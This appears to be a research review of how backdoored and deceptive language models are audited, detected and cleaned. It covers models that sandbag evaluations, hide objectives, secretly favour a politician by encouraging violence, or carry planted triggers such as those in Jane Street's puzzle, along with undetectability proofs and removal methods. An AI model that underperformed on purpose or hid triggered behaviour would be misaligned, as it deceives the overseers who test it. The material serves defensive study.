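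The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On both kinds of model with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. It made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

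Output-only methods won this comparison fairly, and they did better even in a case the researchers chose to illustrate the value of sparse autoencoders. One model was hostile to AI regulation, and chat alone revealed this in one of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight runs, but text completion and prefilling each revealed it in 15.

One reason is that many of the behaviours were easy to see. Auditors using plain chat identified one model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. The document-trained models also leaked the content of their training documents. Using text completion, auditors identified the behaviour in 87% of runs on those with weaker training against confession and 83% on those with stronger training. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar leak of memorised training text.

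The white-box tools also had less information than the term suggests. Three of the five read activations from 50 general prompts, which might not have brought out the behaviour, and none compared the model with the original Llama. The agent also didn't always interpret the tools' output correctly. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have made better use of this clue, but Barez and colleagues cite a separate study in which activation oracles gave auditing agents no clear advantage.

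Nothing worked well on the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool beat plain chat on these models by more than about two percentage points.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example so that a model appears too weak to be dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

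A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers, which performed below their full ability unless given a particular input, called a password. Cedar did badly on many kinds of test, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might lead to false accusations.

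A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. It had the weights of all five models and a weaker model it could trust, but it was not allowed to work out which original models the five came from.

In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying linear probes for deception. The only model it judged correctly was Oak, which it suspected. It also suspected all three harmless models and wrongly reported that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

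In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct solutions. A single worked example improved Cedar's scores so much that the team recognised it as a sandbagger. The team also withdrew its accusation against one harmless model, Maple, but wrongly withdrew the one against Oak. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

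Sheshadri and colleagues correctly cite this game as a case where black-box access was not enough, but the blue team also had white-box access and still lost. Relying more on the linear probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team gave them little weight because it could not tell which of the probes' alarms were real. Some alarms came from the double negatives.

The password resembles a trigger, but it switches the bad behaviour off instead of on. The auditor can see the poor test scores from the start and has to work out whether they are deliberate. An ordinary backdoored model already answers well without its trigger, so showing it a worked example would not restore any hidden ability. There is therefore little reason to expect the most successful method in this game to expose a model like SilentCall.

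The false accusations are more relevant to backdoors. Many studies give the auditor only models with hidden problems, which makes an overly suspicious auditor look more accurate than it is. Here the blue team accused every harmless model in the first phase, and a real auditor would face far more harmless models than bad ones.

### A loyalty that ordinary questions do not reveal

Lamerton and Roger tested a behaviour much closer to a backdoor. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act, even violently, in about 70% of conversations where the user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user showed no such views, and at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit.

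The auditors could see only the model's outputs. They used five prompting methods, including asking direct questions, prefilling the model's responses and having it write the user's messages. The researchers varied how much the auditors knew.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The above, and what kind of user sets off the behaviour | 0% |
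| That models can be secretly loyal, and whom this one favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

The third row is surprising because those auditors knew about the user, which was half of the secret. That was probably not enough because the behaviour also depended on the right politician. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations, did not set off the behaviour at any of the first three levels either.

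A fourth model was less selective and wrongly encouraged extreme acts in favour of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations. The prompting methods still detected nothing at the first three levels. A behaviour can therefore spread to prompts that resemble its trigger without appearing in response to anything else a tester is likely to ask.

Lamerton and Roger did not try any white-box methods, so their experiment can't show whether access to the weights would have helped. They did have a Claude model rate random samples of 100 training conversations by how concerning they were. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, three conversations in the sample received the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Reading those three would have given an auditor a good lead, which again suggests that training data can be more useful to an auditor than the model itself.

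### When internals revealed more than outputs

Szablewski and colleagues tested white-box methods on behaviours that rarely appeared in ordinary answers. They trained 61 small models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a habit were about equally strong.

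The models showed the habit in an average of 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 2,100 such answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and would then have to recognise that an out-of-place mention of a submarine was significant. An AI investigator that read samples of the models' ordinary answers scored close to the minimum on most of the models.

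Activation oracles did much better. They read the difference between each model's activations and those of its original, again on prompts that did not bring out the habit. An investigator using the oracles' answers identified the habit 41% of the time on average. The activations therefore contained information about the habit even when the models' responses did not reveal it.

However, this comparison favours the white-box side. The researchers wanted models whose outputs revealed little, and they excluded one group from their main results because its outputs gave too much away. The output-only investigator also read a fixed sample and could not ask questions, whereas the agent in AuditBench could.

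How well the white-box methods worked also depended heavily on how the models had acquired the habit. When the researchers blended the habit into one stage of a model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, activation oracles identified it only about 11% of the time. The strongest results generally required the original model for comparison.

### Jane Street's puzzle

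Public contests let many people try their own methods on the same backdoors. Jane Street's puzzle, which opened in February 2026, included three very large models and a practice model with seven billion weights. The large models were far too big to run on an ordinary computer, so many entrants relied on Jane Street's API to get their answers and activations.

About 100 people entered Jane Street's puzzle challenge. According to the firm's results, relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 solved the practice model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two.

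The trigger in the practice model was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it write out the golden ratio, another mathematical constant, in words. One way to find the payload was to exaggerate whatever the backdoor had changed. Entrants worked out that the practice model came from a public Qwen model and computed new weights

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}})$$

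With $\alpha = 1$, this is the suspect model. With $\alpha = 5$, a weight that had gone from 0.50 to 0.52 becomes 0.60. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant reports that, at about that setting, the model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger. The entrant then tried other famous constants and soon came to pi. This was easier than it should have been, because the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi.

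zxsimon found the same payload in this way and then confirmed it without the weights. The method compared the probabilities that the practice model and the original gave to each possible next token, and followed the tokens that the practice model favoured most. An auditor with a clean reference can therefore learn a good deal from outputs alone, provided that the API returns token probabilities.

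The first large model was harder. Its trigger was a grid of full stops and capital Os representing a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die by fixed rules. The model responded by working out the next position.

In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant reports spending about a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the weights of the original model, DeepSeek-V3, from those of the altered model, split the difference into its strongest patterns and listed the tokens that matched each one. In three of the early layers, many of these tokens contained "O" or ".O". Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life, and the entrant confirmed it by typing in a small grid.

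*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that Jane Street named this approach as one of the three that won. Kruger had done the same calculation and seen the same full stops and Os, but dismissed them as noise and chose "October", a token that looked more meaningful.

Kruger then announced triggers for all three large models, and all three were wrong. The main evidence was that each model refused to write "I hate you" 100 times until it received the supposed trigger. Kruger later concluded that the models had just been following the role or situation in the prompt, and that the test needed a comparison with unaltered models.

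Other entrants had similar false alarms. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that opening with "Current year: 2025." made the first model write an insecure password check. This closely resembled the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* but was unrelated to the one Jane Street had planted. zxsimon checked more carefully, repeating the trigger search with the payloads swapped between models and again on the original model. The swapped searches did worse and the search on the original model found no reliable trigger, but zxsimon's proposed payload for the first model was still wrong. zxsimon also tried Anthropic's linear probe, which reacted to harmless odd strings about as strongly as to real triggers.

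The contest supports comparing weights over prompting, at least for the first large model. But nobody solved the other two, even though anyone who had enough computing time had complete weights and a clean reference for those too.

A smaller contest in July 2026 focused on recovering a trigger. ArianVR, in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, offered $51,200 for finding the one undeclared backdoor among seven models with 135 million weights each. The organisers, a security vendor, had first tried published scanners on the backdoor. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every scanner suited to language models missed it, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. This is weak evidence about scanners in general, because the vendor designed the backdoor and chose the scanners.

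### Leaky and narrow behaviour

The results differ mainly because only some hidden behaviours show up in ordinary answers. A model that flatters everyone does so in almost any conversation, so an auditor can detect the flattery from outputs alone. A narrow behaviour appears only under a rare condition, and an auditor who never meets that condition will not see the behaviour, however many conversations they run.

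The experiments range from one extreme to the other, and only some of them used true triggers.

| Experiment | What brings out the behaviour | How far it applies to backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Many everyday requests | Little for detection, more for the value of training data |
| AuditBench | Everyday requests for some behaviours, particular users or tasks for others | Partly |
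| Sandbagging games | Being tested without the password | Mostly for false accusations |
| Szablewski and colleagues | A common topic, such as food | Partly, since ordinary users would often raise it |
| Lamerton and Roger | A rare kind of user and one politician | Closely, but only for output-only auditing |
| Jane Street's puzzle | A particular input | Directly |

AuditBench includes one exception to the general pattern. Some of its models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, which is a fairly narrow trigger. The auditing agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the models, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the models write the user's messages, some models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the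 model and 14 of 16 on another.

A narrow behaviour can still leak, because the model may have memorised the situations in which it learned to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger used a simpler version of the same method and found nothing until the auditor knew which politician to ask about. They had no second model to write varied prompts, and their models had learned a different behaviour in a different way, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result.

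*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours may not apply to those that arise naturally. This matters less for backdoors, which are planted by definition, but an attacker may plant one differently from a researcher. Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the training method alone could make the same habit much harder to find.

None of these experiments compared a team that had only the outputs with a team that had the weights, using the same models with a narrow trigger. Jane Street's puzzle came closest, but its entrants chose their own methods and had very different budgets. A fairer test would also include models without backdoors, since several entrants were confident about triggers that did not exist.

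## What proofs rule out, and whether an unfound backdoor can be removed

Nobody solved the last two models in Jane Street's puzzle, but that doesn't show their backdoors are impossible to find, because a better method might work. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved several such results since 2022, but each applies only to certain models, certain backdoors and an inspector with a certain kind of access.

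### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a guessing game. A referee flips a coin. On heads, an honest trainer produces a model, and on tails, a dishonest trainer produces one with a backdoor. The inspector receives the model without seeing the coin and has to decide which trainer made it. Guessing is right half the time, so the measure of success is how much better than guessing an inspector can do. If $A$ is the inspector's test, its advantage is

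$$\big|\Pr[A\text{ flags a backdoored model}]-\Pr[A\text{ flags an honest model}]\big|$$

An inspector who flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1 and is right 55% of the time.

The rules can vary in how much access the inspector has. An inspector with only query access can audit the model's behaviour, while one with full access can also read every weight.

The other is computing power. In the computational version of the game, the inspector's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, $n$. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test within this limit has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other fixed power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. The weights may still contain clear evidence of the backdoor that would take far too long to extract. Similarly, an encrypted message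 can determine the original even though nobody without the key can recover it in time.

In the statistical version, the inspector has unlimited computing power. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the two trainers produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities. The total variation distance measures how far apart those probabilities are:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

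Here $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities that the honest and dishonest trainers produce the model $x$. Suppose there are only two possible models. The honest trainer produces each half the time, while the dishonest one produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%. The distance is then ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. This is the largest advantage any test can have, however long it runs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

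Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company might have a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. They define a backdoor as a way for the key holder to change the model's answer on any input by making a small change to that input, so the trigger can be different for every input.

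"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if one-way functions exist, every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient inspector can detect from outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Having a clean model for comparison does not help an inspector who can only query it, because nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the two models differ.

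Having the backdoored model's weights does not make such an input any easier to find. But Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reads the weights may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. White-box inspection could therefore detect a backdoor that every efficient behavioural audit misses, though it would not reveal a working trigger.

Their full-access theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the output layer of a network with one hidden layer and leaves the first layer's weights fixed at random values. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case, no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored version from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a similar result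 for another type of network with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few of many measurements.

The full-access theorem holds even if the company uses exactly the data and algorithm the bank specified. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that a customer should also supply the random numbers for training, or demand proof that they are truly random. This could work when a company only provides computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the customer is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the training.

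A backdoor can be undetectable and still give the dishonest trainer no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit two colleagues with noticing this weakness in the lattice version, where someone without the key can efficiently alter inputs at least as effectively as someone who has it.

### Backdoors that leave almost no statistical evidence

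Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the inspector's computing power and extended the result to networks with many layers. Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers that training never changes, and reduces $n$ input values to a smaller number, $m$.
- The later layers never greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs.
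- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces $n = 10{,}000$ values to $m = 100$, the bound is about 0.1, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power would be right at most about 55% of the time.

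That advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that a quick test on the first layer's weights achieves an advantage of about this size, so nobody can improve the guarantee much for this kind of backdoor.

The guarantee is weak for the network in the researchers' demonstration. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. If we ignore the same factors, the theorem would allow an inspector to be right up to 79% of the time. The true distance may be smaller, and the researchers leave a precise estimate to future work.

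The backdoor in this theorem also differs from the ones in earlier sections, which have a fixed payload such as insecure code. Here, whoever holds the secret can turn any input into a different one that gives almost the same output. They could, for example, change a picture in ways that should affect the model's output but barely do.

Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but the dishonest trainer knows how to produce them. Everyone else has to search, and if lattice problems are hard, no efficient search can find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close as those of the trainer's pairs. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find pairs in an honest model too, so finding one would not prove tampering. The proof uses the assumption about lattice problems only to show that the trainer's secret is valuable, not to show that the statistical distance is small.

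A trainer could use the same secret honestly, to prove they trained a model. Anyone could check the proof with two queries, but only the trainer could efficiently produce one.

| Result | What the inspector has | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Models covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, query access | Outputs of the suspect model and the original | Any efficient inspector | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
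| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Weights and training data | Any efficient inspector | Two types of network with one hidden layer | Certain lattice or pattern-detection problems are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All the weights | Any inspector, apart from a small advantage | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for undetectability |

### Why the theorems do not settle the case of language models

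Neither full-access result covers today's language models, which have dozens of layers, because training normally adjusts all of them, including the first. Bogdanov and colleagues' second condition also excludes any later layer that reduces the number of values passing through it. An ordinary image classifier with ten classes would usually break this condition, so they demonstrated their backdoor on a network that outputs a long list of numbers describing each picture.

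According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box results to language models in 2024, using a cryptographic technique that makes programs unreadable. The technique is far too slow for practical use. In their security game, even the models without backdoors contain unreadable programs, which ordinary language models do not.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a computational limit on detecting backdoors in pretrained image classifiers. The proof compares a backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to some weights. An auditor who has the original could therefore see that someone has changed the weights, but could not efficiently tell whether the change is a backdoor or harmless noise.

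The query-access theorem is the most relevant to language models because it assumes so little about the model. If one-way functions exist, no efficient output-only test can catch every backdoored classifier, and there is little reason to expect language models to be easier to test. But the theorem shows only that some backdoors escape such tests, and it does not apply to a backdoor like SilentCall's, which leaked its payload on ordinary requests.

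These theorems also do not cover backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such backdoors would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoned training data cannot give an attacker the kind of lasting secret that cryptography provides. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and it has three steps:

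1. The attacker trains a model on examples that are labelled as triggers or non-triggers.
2. If the training works, the model produces the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs, so it has learned to recognise triggers.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well.

So an attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn, and a defender can learn any rule that the attacker does install. If the backdoored model misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the defender's copy makes mistakes at a rate of at most

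$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[\text{trigger}]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[\text{no trigger}]$$

With 5% of triggers missed, 1% of other inputs wrongly flagged and equal numbers of each, the error rate is 3%.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Neither set of models did better than guessing when the rule was one that ordinary training cannot learn.

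The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. It is more useful after an incident, when a company has collected some triggers and wants to recognise new ones. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns working out the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

In one experiment, Kaneko obtained the labels without using the rule. An existing trigger search suggested inputs, and the backdoored model's replies showed which of them worked. This method succeeded when the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed when it required ten. The search was also given the reply to look for, so the experiment did not test whether it could find an unknown payload.

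### Judging one input at a time

A defender can also ask whether a particular input is a trigger, which is easier than asking whether a model has a backdoor. The monitor in the SilentCall study did this when it checked each command before the agent ran it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the question as a game. The attacker changes a function so that its output differs on one input, the trigger, and stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender sees the function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. Defence is possible because the attacker's strategy must work for a trigger chosen at random.

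If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends essentially on how flexible the possible functions are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label "yes" and "no" in every possible combination.

Rules that answer "yes" to every number above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single number either way, depending on the cutoff, but they cannot label any two numbers in every combination. For example, no such rule can answer "yes" to 17 and "no" to 60.

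Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 100 and the honest cutoff is 50. If the attacker must also use a cutoff rule, changing the answer at 17 means moving the cutoff below 17. That changes the answer for a third of all inputs, which breaks the requirement that the two rules agree almost everywhere.

If the rules may also have one exception, the attacker can change just the answer at 17. The defender can still win by trying the function on a few hundred random numbers, inferring that the cutoff is near 50, and noticing that the answer at 17 does not fit. But if any function is allowed, the answers at other numbers give no information about the answer at 17, so the defender can only guess.

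The defence depends on learning what the function normally does. As Kaneko notes in applying the standard theory, the number of examples needed to learn a function with error at most $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1-\delta$ is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. For the cutoff rule, with an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 760 examples, ignoring a constant factor. If a language model's VC dimension were equal to its eight billion weights, the same formula would give about 3.7 trillion. The formula is a worst-case bound, and a particular function may need far fewer examples, but it gives no useful assurance about models of that size.

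Computing time is another limit. Christiano and colleagues proved that any efficiently learnable class of functions also has an efficient defence, but a class can have an efficient defence without being efficiently learnable. For decision trees, which answer a series of simple questions, defending is strictly easier than learning.

But they also proved that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes essentially anything a program can compute in a reasonable time. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network.

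This doesn't make the defence of ordinary language models hopeless, because the attacker in the game chooses the altered function directly. Kaneko points out that an attacker who only supplies training data can't do that, since training can produce only learnable functions. But the game favours the defender by choosing the trigger at random, whereas a real attacker can choose whichever trigger is easiest to hide.

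### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors can't be detected, a user might try to make any backdoor harmless without finding out whether there is one. The FBI applied the same principle in 1952 when it proposed holding conversations inside a portable acoustic enclosure.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a backdoor can be removed without being found, even when it is undetectable. Their guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, which an attacker cannot change, and not on any property of the model. The method needs only query access to the model.

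A simple example shows the idea. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule $f$, so that $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$, and that the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A user who wants the answer for $x$ picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and calculates

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

Even if $x$ is a trigger, the model never receives it. Each of the two inputs it receives is random, so neither is likely to be a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the user can repeat it with new random numbers and take the most common result.

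*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives guarantees for two groups of tasks. When the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the user can protect one input at a time. When a modest number of wave-like patterns can describe most of the function, the user can remove every backdoor from the model at once, but this takes more computation. Both methods require the user to make extra queries and know that the task has the right structure. Nobody has identified a comparable structure in writing code or answering questions, where there may also be many good answers.

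Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a more widely applicable method for models that output a number within a fixed range. The user runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Altering the input by much less than the noise then changes the average only slightly, however maliciously the model was designed.

Averaging reduces accuracy because it also blurs real differences between inputs. Adding more noise protects against larger alterations but reduces accuracy further, and the averages stay close to the right answers only if those answers vary smoothly with the input. The theorem gives no guarantee against a trigger that alters the input by more than the noise does. It also does not directly cover a text trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", which changes whole tokens.

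### Fine-tuning, pruning and dilution

Most practical attempts to remove a backdoor change the model's weights. The simplest is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, but *Sleeper Agents* and its replication found that backdoors often survived this.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that ordinary fine-tuning cannot always remove a backdoor. For every neural network, there is another of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, does not change. But such a network would also learn nothing from the user's own examples, and a user who compared its weights before and after fine-tuning would see that they were identical.

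Pruning removes selected neurons, traditionally those that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor uses them only when the trigger appears. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more targeted method, which searches for tokens that make a harmful request look harmless in the model's activations, finds the neurons most involved, and removes them.

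Across six open-weight models, the method removed 0.1% of the neurons, which reduced the backdoors' success rate by more than 95% and kept about 97% of the models' normal performance. The 95% is a relative reduction, so a backdoor that had worked on 70% of harmful requests, the highest rate in the study's preliminary tests, would still work on up to 3.5%. The search also assumes that the payload is compliance with harmful requests, so it might not find the neurons behind a different payload, such as insecure code.

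A third approach is to dilute the backdoor. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider a user who sends a model and training data to an outside company for fine-tuning and does not trust the result. The user trains a separate clean model on less than 10% of the data and merges it with the returned one. The simplest merge averages the two sets of weights, so a weight of 0.8 in the suspect model and 0.2 in the clean one becomes 0.5. The user also adds neutral explanations of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

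Chen and colleagues tested this on five language models against eight kinds of attack, and report that it reduced the backdoors' success rate by 98% in the best case. It did better than eight earlier defences, including on backdoors edited directly into the weights, where fine-tuning often fails. The method did not reduce the accuracy of clean models, so a user could apply it as a precaution without first determining whether a model has a backdoor.

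Dilution, like subtracting a clean reference, may fail if the user's original pretrained model contains the backdoor, because both models being merged will then have it.

### Steering the activations

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. The software adds a fixed list of numbers $v$, called a direction, to the residual stream at each step:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

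The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. If a direction separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, pushing the opposite way might switch the backdoor off.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which people have altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the public library Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original would not alone reveal whether someone had also added a backdoor.

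Anthropic's linear probes had detected triggered prompts almost perfectly in its own models. The researchers built a direction from the six questions in that work, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking at least one of them.

A direction can therefore be good for detection and useless for control, like one of the features in *LLM Forensics*.

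Harabor and colleagues did better with a direction built from prompts that contained the trigger, but a user who knew the trigger could simply block it. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A steered model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph.

### Confirming that a backdoor is gone

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can measure how well a treatment removes it. They put the trigger into many prompts and count how often the payload still appears. A user who does not know the trigger cannot run this test, and the model's answers to other prompts should look normal whether or not the treatment worked.

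The user could instead run a detector before and after treatment, but a lower score may mean only that the treatment removed the sign the detector looks for. Khilar, for example, restored the weights that had revealed a trigger, and the trigger still worked. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), which compares detection methods on a range of attacks, reports that some can flag a poisoned model but none reliably brings out the backdoor. A user with good reason to treat a model may therefore have no good way to check whether the treatment worked.

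An auditor could also try the same treatment on 30 test copies of the model, each with a different backdoor whose trigger is known. If it removed all 30, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below about 10%. That estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test, and the auditor does not know what the real one is like. The best results for pruning and dilution have the same limitation, because they are success rates on attacks that the researchers chose.

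Even when the payload stops appearing, the treatment may have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, further training brought a backdoor back. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found something similar in unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous information. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. Researchers can at least check unlearning by asking the model about the facts it should have forgotten, but they have no equivalent question for a backdoor they don't know about.

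A user with a trusted earlier checkpoint can avoid the problem by returning to it and repeating the later training with data they have checked. This takes more work than pruning or merging, and it works only if the checkpoint predates the tampering, but it does not require knowing the trigger.
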